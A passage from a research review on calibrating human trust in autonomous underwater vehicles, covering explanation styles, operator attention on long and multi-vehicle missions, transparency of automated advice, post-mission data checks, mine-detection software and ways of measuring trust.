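*Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents* (Gavriilidis, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Heriot-Watt, brings together the imitation models, templates and language models. It reports that both kinds of model approximated a vehicle's autonomy satisfactorily, and it identifies the styles of explanation that most improve situation awareness. The abstract gives findings on accuracy, situation awareness and users' preferences, but mentions greater trust only as an expected benefit.

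### Why a list of events can mislead

The largest experiment from Heriot-Watt used a simulated ground robot instead of an AUV. *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Robb, Liu and Hastie, 2023) analysed responses from 238 members of the public. Each person watched videos of two successful inspection missions and five that failed, for example because of a low battery. After each video, they chose from a list what they thought had happened and rated their confidence. They then read an explanation and answered again.

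The explanations differed in whether they included the robot's earlier actions (history) and the circumstances behind the problem (context). The table shows each of the five styles adapted to a spiralling AUV, along with its results for the ground robot. "Higher" means significantly higher than for people who read only the robot's goal.

| Style | Invented example for an AUV | Correct diagnosis | Confidence | Trust |
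|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | The vehicle's goal is to survey area 2. | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Action | The vehicle could not continue towards area 2. | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Action and context | The vehicle could not continue towards area 2 because it had detected a leak. | Higher | Higher | No significant difference |
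| Action and history | The vehicle finished area 1 and set off for area 2, then began to rise and could not continue. | No significant difference | Higher | No significant difference |
| Action, history and context | The vehicle finished area 1 and set off for area 2, then began to rise because it had detected a leak and could not continue. | Higher | Higher | Higher |

History without context made people more confident, but their diagnoses were no more accurate and, if anything, slightly worse. This matters for AUVs because a ship's software can often list a vehicle's recent actions without knowing their cause. An operator who reads that the vehicle finished one area, turned east and began to climb may feel well informed, but the list doesn't show whether it is climbing to get a satellite fix or because of a leak. The software should add something like "cause unknown, no health report since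 14:10".

The improvement in diagnosis is less surprising, because the explanations with context practically contained the answer. The researchers had written these explanations to match the faults, so the experiment did not show whether people would notice a false one, which would be useful to know when explanations are based on incomplete data. The participants were also not trained operators, who might prefer shorter explanations.

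People who received both history and context trusted the robot more than those who read only its goal or its action. But the robot failed in five of the seven videos in every group, so this difference did not reflect better performance. The higher trust could still be partly justified, since someone who knows the battery was low can expect the robot to do better after charging. A single trust score can't distinguish that reasoning from simple reassurance.

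Robb and colleagues conclude that explanations can help rebuild trust after an error. They measured trust only once, after all the videos, so they could not observe it falling and recovering.

### Why understanding improves more reliably than trust

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025, revised 2026) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships and concludes that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. According to the review, the effect on trust also depends on how reliable and predictable the system is, whether it helps with the task, and any biases from earlier training.

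Much of the evidence for this conclusion comes from research on cars. Zhang and colleagues draw on *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, in which Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf reviewed 25 studies of automated driving to see what ship designers could learn from them. Explanations significantly improved understanding in all six studies that measured it. Of the 14 that measured trust, five found a clear increase, and two found an increase that depended on the timing of the explanation or the perceived risk. Six found an increase that was not significant, and one found no effect.

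The contrast may partly reflect how researchers measured understanding and trust. Five of the six studies of understanding used questionnaires written for that study, while 11 of the 14 studies of trust used established ones. Participants may also say that an explanation helped them understand simply because it told them something. Many of the trust studies were small, with a median of 40 participants among those that tested for significance, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

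Explanations can have a mixed effect on trust and still work well. If an operator learns that an AUV surfaced for a routine position fix, trust should stay the same or recover. But trust in the navigation should fall if the explanation is that the navigation software failed for the third time that week. An explanation that raised trust equally in both cases would be persuasive but would make calibration worse. None of the 14 car studies found that explanations reduced trust, which is fine if the cars drove well but worrying if some drove badly.

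Explanations can also change how actively people make decisions. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) tested extra layers of information about an automated system's decisions. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next. However, the extra information did not improve every level of situation awareness, and participants tended towards passive decision-making. An AUV operator who receives a neat explanation for the spiral might likewise stop looking for other causes.

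An explanation can keep the operator involved by including a prediction they can check. For example, a message that the vehicle is rising for a satellite fix can include the time it should be back at its survey depth, such as 14:20. An operator who finds the vehicle still at the surface at 14:30 has a specific reason to doubt the explanation and look for a fault.

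## Supervising long missions and several vehicles

A forecast such as "back at survey depth by 14:20" helps only if someone checks the display at 14:20. Nobody can watch a 26-hour dive without a break, and for most of it there is little to see. An operator with several vehicles has more to look at but must divide attention among them.

Few researchers have studied operators supervising AUVs on long missions or supervising several AUVs at once. The most relevant experiment lasted half an hour and used simulated AUVs, and the best evidence about longer watches comes from simulated aircraft and boats.

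### What happens to attention on a quiet watch

*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) tested how people behave when they have almost nothing to do. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, each participant spent four hours supervising four simulated vehicles, none of them underwater: two unarmed drones, an armed drone and a robot boat. Software planned the routes, while participants approved new plans, identified targets and authorised attacks. The simulator released only four targets, one an hour. Thirty people provided usable data.

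The required tasks took 1.9 per cent of participants' time, or less than five minutes in four hours. Participants made extra work for themselves by replanning and adding searches, so they were busy for 11.4 per cent of the time in total. They received prompts to replan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group, but all three groups were about equally busy.

Videos showed that participants gave the display their full attention for 34 per cent of the session. They watched it while doing something else for 22 per cent and ignored it for 44 per cent, mostly to read, use their phones or do homework. Full attention declined until the third hour and then levelled off.

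Operators could be distracted and still perform well. The best performer gave the display her full attention 75 per cent of the time. The runner-up ignored it for 37 per cent of the session and spent about two hours in a political argument, but he looked back at the display about 42 times an hour. People who paid more attention tended to find and destroy targets faster, but the correlation was weak (0.37).

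Participants with the extra work found and destroyed targets faster, but they answered the command centre's questions about the mission less accurately. Their vehicles also tracked targets less well, which Hart attributes to people interrupting the automatic planner.

A bored AUV supervisor might likewise keep adjusting a survey that was going well. In the mission log this would look like undertrust, even if the supervisor trusted the vehicle completely and just wanted something to do. Hart did not measure trust, so the experiment can't show how often boredom explains an intervention.

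There is only poor evidence that regular reminders help operators stay attentive. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had nine people supervise the same kinds of simulated vehicle in two four-hour sessions, one with timed chimes and one without. The chimes did not significantly change attention or performance, and they confused some participants who were already working. These participants were unusually attentive, ignoring the display only 12 per cent of the time, so the chimes had little room to improve their attention.

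Mkrtchyan and colleagues think the chimes may have helped the most distracted participant, who scored above the group's average with them and below it without them. But his own score was lower with the chimes, possibly because he had them in his first session, when he had less practice. One person's results aren't enough to tell whether chimes help distracted operators.

Another option could be to select operators who concentrate well. Schrom, Sparks and colleagues (2025) gave short attention tests to 65 US Navy operators of real underwater vehicles before a five-day exercise with round-the-clock missions. Among the six platoons, those with higher average scores tended to make fewer errors when analysing data after missions (correlation −0.81).

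That correlation is weak evidence, because instructors recorded only three such errors across all six platoons. The researchers also did not know who had made each error, so when scoring individuals they counted it against everyone in the platoon who was awake. When they allowed for differences between platoons, the correlation was no longer significant. A navy should not yet select AUV operators on this basis.

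### A simulated survey with several AUVs

The preprint *Trust, Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in Multi-AUV Control* reports the experiment closest to the work of a multi-AUV operator. Ninety-five participants used a simulator of a real prototype system, with data from field trials. Their main task was to monitor several AUVs of different types for 30 minutes during a rapid environmental assessment, a quick survey of conditions in an area.

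To make participants pay attention, the researchers had them correct occasional drift in a vehicle's navigation. Participants also classified underwater images to find anomalies, a task that stood in for the analysis that normally follows a mission. The researchers varied the background sound and periodically asked participants about their trust and situation awareness.

Trust stayed stable despite the intermittent errors. Having to attend to the corrections did not improve people's situation awareness. In noisy surroundings, tone alerts made people respond faster to the errors.

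The finding on situation awareness fits Hart's, since the busiest people in that experiment also knew less about the mission. An operator can correct a drift by looking at one vehicle's position, without working out why it drifted or whether another vehicle has enough battery to finish. Designers therefore can't assume that small chores will keep operators informed. Asking operators every half hour to predict when each vehicle will finish might work better, because they would have to think about the whole mission, but nobody seems to have tested this.

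Tones are probably most useful for alerting operators who are busy with something else, as these participants were with the images. Reacting a few seconds faster matters less at sea. A vehicle travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers only 7.5 metres in 5 seconds, far less than it may have moved since its last message. A tone saves much more time if the operator would not otherwise have looked for 20 minutes.

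The simulated survey also lasted only 30 minutes. Attention in Hart's experiment declined over hours, so the survey can't show how trust or the response to tones would hold up overnight.

### Two readings of stable trust

Trust may have stayed stable because participants could see and fix the drift errors, and rightly judged that they did little harm. Or participants may have failed to adjust their trust, and would have kept trusting the vehicles however often they drifted.

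How much trust should change depends on how many errors people saw and what they expected. Suppose a participant initially believes that a vehicle's navigation will hold in 95 per cent of five-minute periods, and gives that belief as much weight as 20 periods of experience. Three vehicles over 30 minutes provide 18 more periods. If drift occurs in 3 of them, the participant should now expect the navigation to hold in 34 periods out of 38, or 89 per cent. On a trust scale from 1 to 7, a proportional drop would be only a third of a point, which could easily look like no change.

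If drift occurred in 9 of the 18 periods, the estimate should fall to 74 per cent and trust should fall by about 1.3 points. Stable trust would then be hard to justify, unless the participant thought drift hardly mattered. The preprint's abstract gives no error rate, so its main finding fits both readings. Average trust can also stay level while some people's trust rises and other people's falls.

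Researchers could separate the two readings with a few changes to the experiment:

| Change to the experiment | If people judge the errors sensibly | If people fail to adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Give some participants five times as many drift errors | They trust the navigation less than the others do | Both groups trust it about equally |
| Make one vehicle drift more than the rest | They trust that vehicle less and check it more | They treat all the vehicles alike |
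| Make some errors impossible to correct | Trust falls when an error spoils the survey | Trust stays the same |
| Ask how likely each vehicle is to drift in the next five minutes | Forecasts move towards the true rate | Forecasts stay near their starting point |

The last of these would be the most useful, because it separates what people expect from how much they mind it. Someone can correctly predict frequent drift and still be content to use the vehicle. Researchers could also score the forecasts against what happened.

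The experiment is the first of two, so the second may help, but a change in trust would not prove good judgement. In *Perceiving Uncertainty*, a pilot study in which 18 people planned AUV routes, an AI agent tried to make them doubt their own performance. The realism of the agent's face affected their trust in it, although a face doesn't indicate how good a route is.

### Advice about which vehicle to send

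Software may also advise an operator with several vehicles on which one to use. Shayne Loft and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have studied this in a series of fairly large experiments. Participants choose between two vehicles for each mission, and software recommends one. The vehicles are aerial, ground or surface craft, never underwater. Participants also make one decision at a time, so the experiments test how people use advice rather than how well they follow several missions at once.

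In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people 120 missions each. The software was reliable on 65 per cent of missions for some participants and 90 per cent for others. Everyone saw how it scored the two vehicles, and half also saw how it had adjusted the scores for hazards such as thunderstorms.

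People trusted the more reliable software more, as they should. The extra information made decisions faster and more accurate, reduced workload, and removed the additional disuse caused by low reliability. But it did not prevent the misuse associated with high reliability. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to people checking advice less when it is usually right. The same could happen on a long AUV mission, where an operator may check status reports less carefully after reading many sound ones.

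*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a similar experiment in which 131 students received advice from software that was right 75 per cent of the time. More transparency led to faster correct decisions, lower workload and higher trust. Participants accepted more of the correct advice but were no better at rejecting the wrong advice.

Suppose an AUV's advice is correct in 75 of 100 missions, and transparency raises people's acceptance of correct advice from 80 to 88 per cent, while they still reject 60 per cent of the wrong advice. They would make 81 correct choices instead of 75, but they would still accept 10 bad recommendations. If a bad recommendation could send an AUV under ice without enough battery, those 10 matter more than the 6 extra correct choices.

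The rise in trust was partly reasonable, since participants used the software's advice better when they could see more of the reasoning. But the software was no more reliable, and participants became more inclined to agree with it whether it was right or wrong.

Telling people how confident the software was gave no overall benefit. When the software was only "somewhat confident", they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice.

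Other experiments make the case for transparency less clear. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could check advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. Transparency did not improve accuracy or change workload, but people checked less with it. When more money was at stake, they checked more, rejected more wrong advice and reported a higher workload. In a separate 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

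Letting operators choose how much information the automation shows them does not seem to solve the problem. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who could choose the level of transparency were no more accurate than those with a fixed level. An AUV team might do better to mark the few decisions that could lead to the loss of a vehicle and require a separate check of each, even though this adds work.

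### How many vehicles one operator can supervise

Constant supervision takes a lot of people. Landreth and Pfau, two US Navy submarine officers, modelled how many UUVs a future attack submarine could use. Each extra person on board needs food, a bunk and oxygen, so a large UUV crew could shorten the submarine's own mission.

In their first model, they copied the staffing of large armed drones and assigned one crew to each operating UUV. They then let each crew supervise either 3 vehicles that ask for help when they need it or 18 that work without input. The table shows some of the results.

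| UUVs each crew can supervise | Crews on board | UUVs on board | Miles scanned in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 240 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 240 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 659 |
| 18 | 2 | 8 | 659 |

When each crew supervises one vehicle at a time, adding five UUVs brings no benefit. This is consistent with the crews' hours, since if each crew works half the day, four crews can supervise only two vehicles at a time. In the model's more productive arrangements, each vehicle is in use about 69 per cent of the time, so an average of 5.5 out of eight would be in use at once. Supervising them one to one would take 11 crews.

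The ratios of 3 and 18 are assumptions, and Landreth and Pfau call 3 a first approximation that experiments might raise. The model therefore shows what a submarine would gain if one crew could supervise several UUVs, but it doesn't test whether a crew can do so. They kept one crew per vehicle for tasks such as using weapons, and proposed the loosest supervision only for missions that don't involve attacks.

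One-to-one supervision is also less useful under water than in the air. Landreth and Pfau expect distant UUVs to send only occasional status updates, so a crew assigned to one vehicle would spend most of its time waiting.

A team can estimate how many vehicles one operator can supervise from how much attention each vehicle needs. Hart cites evidence that operators' performance drops when they are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. If each AUV needs 5 minutes of work an hour, 8 vehicles keep the operator busy for 67 per cent of the time, and a ninth would push that above 70 per cent. One person could supervise 18 only if each needed less than about 2 minutes 20 seconds an hour.

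The average overstates how many vehicles an operator can supervise when problems are urgent. If requests for help come at random, there is a 15 per cent chance that another vehicle will need help while the operator spends 5 minutes on one of three. With eight vehicles, the chance is 44 per cent. Requests will overlap more often than this at sea, because one strong current can affect every vehicle at once.

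When one of several AUVs develops a fault, the operator has to decide whether to doubt the others. A loose connector on one vehicle gives little reason to doubt the rest, unless the same person assembled them all, but a fault in navigation software is a reason to doubt every vehicle that runs it. A display that shows which vehicles share a software version would help the operator tell these cases apart.

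The team also needs to decide what each operator is responsible for. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020), a review of underwater and aerial vehicles, leaves open whether to divide responsibility by fleet, mission or task. Giving one person all the navigation and another all the sonar may suit their skills, but each vehicle should still have one named person who decides whether to recall it. Otherwise, when a vehicle stops reporting, two operators may each assume that the other has noticed.

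### Choosing alerts and check-in times

An operator learns very little by looking at the display more often than messages arrive. The runner-up in Hart's experiment looked back about every 86 seconds, which was useful because his display kept changing. If an AUV reports every 10 minutes, an operator who looks that often will see most messages about seven times. Checking just after each message is due gives nearly the same information. If each check takes one minute, checking on this schedule takes 10 per cent of the operator's time for one vehicle and 40 per cent for four.

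The interval between messages should depend on how quickly a fault could become serious. If messages come every 10 minutes and 30 per cent are lost at random, news of a fault will take about 9 minutes to arrive on average. That delay is acceptable over an open plain. But a vehicle 1 kilometre from an exclusion zone and heading towards it at 1.5 metres per second will reach it in 11 minutes, and the only message due in that time may be lost. If the vehicle reports every 2 minutes, at least five messages are due, and the chance of losing all five is about 1 in 400. The operator also needs time to get a command back to the vehicle.

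Between checks, an alert should sound only when something needs the operator's decision, such as a fault or an overdue message, and not at set intervals.

Vibrating alerts could help when a control room is noisy or an operator is looking elsewhere. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people who monitored ground and aerial vehicles reported better situation awareness with vibrating alerts than with visual ones alone, and no higher workload. They rated their own awareness, so the vibration may have made them feel better informed than they were.

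False alerts add up across vehicles. At the stricter of the two position-error limits described earlier, one AUV on course would set off about 2.5 false alerts in a 12-hour dive, so eight would set off about 20. At the looser limit, the eight together would set off about one false alert every two or three dives. The more vehicles a team adds, the stronger the case for sounding a tone only at the looser limit.

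Shorter watches may also help, since attention in Hart's experiment had fallen by the second hour, but Hart also cites research on Predator drone crews who were bored and tired even on four-hour shifts. Each change of watch also brings in someone who hasn't followed the dive. The outgoing operator should pass on any doubts along with the vehicle's position and battery level, because a newcomer who sees only a normal display has no reason to suspect a problem.

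## Deciding whether to accept the results after recovery

Once an AUV is back on deck, its operators can copy the full logs and images and settle many of the doubts they had during the dive. They then have to decide whether the data are good enough to use and whether to change their opinion of the vehicle. These are separate decisions, because cloudy water can ruin the photographs from a healthy AUV, and an AUV with a failing motor can still finish a usable map.

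Mine surveys are the hardest case because the most important result is often that there are no mines. An image of empty seabed looks the same whether there is no mine or the sonar has missed one.

### Checking the data

The best time to check the data is before the ship leaves, when repeating a survey line is still easy. Suppose an AUV has searched a square kilometre of seabed with a sonar that images a strip 60 metres wide. The planned lines are 50 metres apart, so neighbouring strips should overlap by 10 metres.

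The team starts by comparing the actual track with the planned one. The logs should contain a reason for any departure.

The operator next checks for gaps in coverage. If a current pushed one line 15 metres sideways and left a gap 5 metres wide, 5,000 square metres of seabed would go unsearched over a kilometre. The track would still look almost perfect on a chart of the whole area. A map of sonar coverage shows the gap much more clearly.

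Then the team checks that the sensors worked. A full disk may hold blank images, so someone has to look at them. If 10 per cent of the images are bad, a random sample of 20 has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Bad images often come in runs, so it is better to spread the sample across every survey line.

Operators can check the position error by comparing the vehicle's own estimate with the first satellite fix after it surfaces. An error of 40 metres means a diver may have to search about 5,000 square metres around a suspicious object, compared with about 300 for an error of 10 metres. The fix shows only the error at the end of the dive. If the same rock appears on two survey lines, the distance between its two recorded positions gives an idea of the error earlier in the dive. The position error matters even more when a second vehicle has to find the suspicious object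 again. Dugelay (2019), writing about NATO mine hunting, lists passing on a target's location and its accuracy among the difficulties of using several vehicles together.

Finally, the team can test the whole process with objects whose positions it knows. A wreck from an earlier survey should reappear in the right place, but finding it is weak evidence that the process would detect smaller objects. Dummy mines are a better test if they lie on the same kind of seabed as the real search and the analyst doesn't know where they are. Even if the analyst finds all 10 dummies, the true detection rate could be as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The analyst would have to find 29 out of 29 to raise that lower limit to 90 per cent.

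If a check fails, the team can still accept most of the map and send the vehicle back to resurvey the 5-metre strip.

### Reports written by software

REGIME, the reporting system described earlier, can also summarise the logs after recovery. It uses the navigation log to identify the surveys and close inspections the vehicle carried out, then matches them to the plan with an algorithm that biologists use to compare DNA sequences.

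Suppose the plan was to survey areas A and B and inspect one object, but the log shows a survey of only area A and inspections of two objects. The report would list the missing survey of area B and the extra inspection. Other parts of the software search for the cause of an abort, pick out important log messages and flag sudden jumps in the recorded position.

Hastie and colleagues compared the software's list of events with lists that people had made by hand. They scored it with this formula:

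Accuracy = 1 − (S + D + I)/N

S is the number of events that the software classified as the wrong kind, D is the number it missed, I is the number it reported that did not happen, and N is the true number of events. If a mission had 10 events and the software missed one and reported one that did not happen, the software would score 80 per cent.

The software made no mistakes on the 28 real missions that the researchers had used to tune it. On 215 others, it scored 79.4 per cent and got every event right in 78.6 per cent of missions, so it made at least one mistake in about 46. On simulated missions, it got everything right 95 per cent of the time, or 84 per cent when the missions included exclusion zones, which the researchers had not designed it to handle.

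The reports in the REGIME study are accurate enough for a first draft, but someone should check them against the track. Some users in the study wanted to know where the information came from, and linking each sentence to the relevant part of the log would make checking easier. The study tested the reports with users only during a mission, so it doesn't show whether they help people decide to accept or reject data. A report can be correct that the vehicle finished its survey even if half the sonar images are unusable.

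### Software that looks for mines

Automatic target recognition is software that searches images for particular kinds of object. In mine hunting, it typically picks out bright echoes in sonar images, then classifies each as a possible mine or something harmless. On flat sand, a mine tends to stand out as a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it. Ripples and boulders also produce echoes and shadows, so the software can do much worse on seabeds that have them.

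Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, tested this with 500,000 small images from three places. Synthetic aperture sonar combines echoes from successive positions to make a sharper picture. They trained 14 versions of neural networks on images from two places and tested them on images from the third, rotating the places so that each served once as the test.

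Every network classified its training images almost perfectly. On the unfamiliar sites, their average precision, a score out of 100 for finding targets without raising false alarms, ranged from 57 to 90. Larger networks usually did better, and two small ones from earlier research scored only 55 and 57. These results are good evidence that the software has improved, and that a near-perfect score on familiar seabed is of little use for predicting performance on new seabed.

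Performance at sea would probably be lower. Moore and colleagues appear to have chosen each network's settings using the same sites on which they report its results. The test images also contained about 7 targets for every 30 other objects, a far higher proportion than in most real surveys. If the software found 92 per cent of the targets in that mix and 92 per cent of its alarms were real, only about 24 per cent of its alarms would be real with one target for every 159 other objects, as in another of their image sets. The networks also saw only objects that a simpler detector had already picked out, so the scores exclude any mine that the detector missed.

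More varied training images should help, but Blanford and Williams note in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers* that the software needs many different views of each target, and that collecting them at sea can be too expensive. *SCTD 3.0* (2026) presents a large new collection of sonar images from real surveys.

A team can also divide images between expert operators and software according to how difficult the seabed makes it to recognize threats. *Human in the loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition* describes a test of this with images from real mine-hunting exercises off Belgium. The researchers mapped the difficulty of each part of the seabed, used the map to assign the images, and concluded that people should be an integral part of the process. *Automatic small scale sea floor characterization*, a project at Belgium's military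 academy, the Koninklijke Militaire School, that ended in August 2025, aimed to feed measurements of the seabed into the recognition software in real time. Either approach gives analysts a reason to trust the software more on some images than on others.

### Whether analysts trust the software appropriately

The 2026 work on sonar images measures the software's accuracy, not analysts' trust. In the most relevant experiment on trust, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked 70 people from a Canadian university to look for mines in sonar images. They had inserted artificial mines into half of the images. Participants completed two rounds without software and two with it, one for each of the settings below.

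| Setting | False alarms in 50 images without a mine | Misses in 50 images with a mine | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 6 | 11 | 83% |
| More false alarms | 12 | 5 | 83% |

Half the participants knew the false-alarm rate in advance. They trusted the software more than the others did, and the change of setting had less effect on how readily they reported a mine. But they were no better at telling mines from other objects. Trust did not differ significantly between the two settings, which is reasonable if people cared only about the total number of errors. A navy that fears misses far more than false alarms should prefer the second setting.

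The software did not improve the participants' performance either. They were right 84 per cent of the time in their second round without it, and 81 or 82 per cent with it. The software alone was right 83 per cent of the time, so it could offer little help once people had practised. It could still help tired analysts with thousands of images to view, but this experiment didn't test that.

Read in the order printed, the instructions also told participants that the setting with more false alarms might detect fewer mines, when it actually detected more. This may be a misprint in the article. If participants actually received these instructions, the experiment is weaker evidence about how accurate information affects trust.

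Experts can also follow software too closely. In *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2015) tested 12 expert analysts of radar images. When the software was more reliable, the analysts found more targets but also raised more false alarms, perhaps because they accepted more of its suggestions, including some of the wrong ones.

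### How much risk a clear result leaves

A clear result lowers the chance that a mine is present, but how far it lowers it depends on how good the survey was at finding mines. If *p* is the chance of a mine before the survey, *d* is the detection rate and there are no false alarms, the chance after a clear result is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 similar areas contain one mine each, so *p* is 10 per cent. A survey that detects 90 per cent of mines will miss 10 mines. It will report those 10 areas and the 900 empty ones as clear, so 10 of the 910 areas reported clear, or 1.1 per cent, will still contain a mine. If the survey detects only 60 per cent, it will miss 40 mines, and 40 of the 940 areas reported clear, or 4.3 per cent, will contain one.

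A team trusts a survey too much if it measures a detection rate of 90 per cent on flat sand and then applies it to a rippled seabed where the true rate is 60 per cent. It will think the remaining risk is 1.1 per cent when it is nearly four times as high. If the navy opens an area to ships only when the risk is below 2 per cent, it will open this one by mistake, because meeting that limit requires a detection rate of at least 82 per cent. This can happen even if the vehicle followed its route perfectly and the team's arithmetic is right.

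The chance of a missed mine increases with the number of areas a shipping route crosses. If a route crosses 20 such areas and all of them have clear results, the chance that at least one still contains a mine is 20 per cent at the higher detection rate and 58 per cent at the lower one.

False alarms change the calculation slightly, because some empty areas no longer get a clear result. If *f* is the chance of a false alarm in an empty area, the last term becomes (1 − p)(1 − f). With a 10 per cent chance of a mine in each image, the chance that a mine remains after a clear result would be 2.7 per cent at Knocton and colleagues' first setting and 1.4 per cent at the second. The second setting roughly halves the remaining risk, but its extra false alarms leave more objects to inspect.

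### When a second survey is worth its cost

A second survey is worth paying for if it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. That expected saving is the chance that a mine remains, multiplied by the share of remaining mines the survey would find and by the average loss from leaving one in place. For example, if a survey costs $75,000 and each remaining mine would cause an average loss of $5 million, allowing for the chance that no ship sets it off, the survey is worth paying for when the chance that a mine remains, multiplied by the share the survey would find, is more than 1.5%.

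| Next survey | Chance that a mine remains | Share of remaining mines it would find | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second survey, if the detection rate is 90% | 1.1% | 90% | $49,000 |
| Second survey, if the rate is 60% and the two surveys miss mines independently | 4.3% | 60% | $128,000 |
| Second survey, if the rate is 60% but it mostly misses the same mines | 4.3% | 20% | $43,000 |
| Third survey, after two independent clear results at 60% | 1.7% | 60% | $52,000 |

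The second survey is worth $75,000 only in the case with a 60 per cent detection rate and independent misses. A team in that case that wrongly believes its detection rate is 90 per cent will decide against the survey and leave the mines in place. A team that underestimates a good sonar will pay for a survey it doesn't need.

Repeating the same lines with the same sonar may achieve little, because a mine hidden behind a boulder will probably stay hidden. Crossing the area at right angles to the original lines or using a different sensor gives a better chance of finding it. *Automatic Target Recognition for Mine Countermeasure Missions Using Forward-Looking Sonar Data* points out that sensors that show more detail generally cover less ground. A detailed sensor is therefore well suited to a small, rocky patch or a list of suspicious objects. But inspecting only the listed objects cannot reveal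 a mine that the first survey missed.

The calculation is less useful when lives are at stake and people can't agree on how to value a loss. A navy can instead set a maximum risk and keep surveying until the risk is within that limit.

### Learning from the mission

Reviewing the mission as a team in a debrief can help operators connect their decisions with the results. Johnson (2011), in *The Design and Implementation of a System for the Automatic Generation of Narrative Debriefs*, tested software that turns mission logs into a narrated replay. The software is designed to keep causes close to their effects, even if this means replaying events out of order.

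Johnson ran three experiments using simulated missions, with 12, 6 and 5 participants. People watched a debrief, then a short animated film to clear their short-term memory, and then described the mission. For an offshore repair mission, they recalled an average of 10.6 out of 11 events after the narrative debrief, 8.3 after one in strict time order, and 8 after controlling a replay themselves. Those differences were statistically significant, but the smaller ones for a mine-hunting mission were not.

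Across all the missions, the narrative version's advantage was significant only after Johnson excluded one participant, who had described an AUV that wasn't there. That participant had just watched the narrative version, so the exclusion favoured that version. The narrative version also gave more of the reasons for the vehicles' actions, which may have helped as much as the order of events. The experiments tested memory and did not show whether a debrief improves later decisions about a vehicle.

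To decide whether to accept a mission's results, a team needs records it can compare across missions. These should include the type of seabed, the sensor and software version, the doubts operators had during the dive, how they responded and what the logs later showed. Suppose a team has found 28 of 30 dummy mines on sand and 12 of 20 on ripples. Its overall detection rate is 80 per cent, but its rate is 93 per cent on sand and only 60 per cent on ripples.

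Teams naturally spend more time on failed missions, but reviewing only those can make a sign look more alarming than it is. Suppose 10 of a vehicle's last 100 dives failed, and its first status message was late on 8 of those 10. If the message was also late on 36 of the 90 successful dives, only 8 of the 44 dives with a late message failed, or 18 per cent. That is still well above the 4 per cent for dives without one, so a late message deserves attention but doesn't justify an automatic recall.

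Mine hunters face a similar bias when divers inspect only the objects that the software flags. The team then learns how many alarms are false but almost nothing about how many mines the software misses. Over years of working this way, an analyst could see the false-alarm rate fall and come to trust the software more, even if it was missing more mines than before. Regularly placing dummy mines on every kind of seabed the team surveys would reveal such an increase in missed mines.

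## Testing whether trust matches reliability

To find out whether a training scheme or interface has calibrated operators' trust or merely raised it, testers have to change how well the vehicle performs and see whether operators respond. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes this as the typical test of appropriate trust, in which researchers manipulate a system's trustworthiness and measure how much people rely on it. A survey that asks only about trust is not enough, because an analyst who trusted mine-detection software more each year would count as a success even if the software was missing more mines.

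The US Department of Defense's guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) includes calibrated trust among the areas to test during development. But the department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together as "not yet comprehensive or mature". AUV testers therefore have to assemble their own measures from questionnaires, records of behaviour and tests of mental models.

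### Asking operators about their trust

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) lists 30 ways of measuring trust, about half of them self-reports. Researchers most often wrote their own questions, which makes results hard to compare between studies.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues used an established trust scale in their experiment on AUV explanations. Kristin Schaefer developed the scale for robots, with 40 items in the full version and 14 in a shorter one. People estimate what percentage of the time the robot will have certain qualities, such as being dependable, and their answers give a score from 0 to 100. They can complete the scale before and after using the robot to measure how their trust changes.

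This score and a vehicle's success rate are both percentages, but they measure different things. HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) lists "friendly" and "pleasant" among the items, and notes that Schaefer's paper does not define trust. Suppose an AUV completes 90 per cent of its missions, and an operator gives it 90 for "dependable", 90 for "reliable", 20 for "friendly" and 40 for "pleasant". The average is 60, which looks like undertrust, although the operator judged the vehicle's dependability correctly. Kohn and colleagues consider the scale's shorter version better suited to automation.

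A forecast is easier to check. Before each mission, operators can estimate the chance that the vehicle will finish and bring back usable data. Testers can then calculate the Brier score, which is the average squared error:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the forecast for mission *i*, oᵢ is 1 if the mission succeeded and 0 if it failed, and N is the number of missions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the mission succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. A display that makes operators more optimistic about every mission will improve their average score only if they were too pessimistic before.

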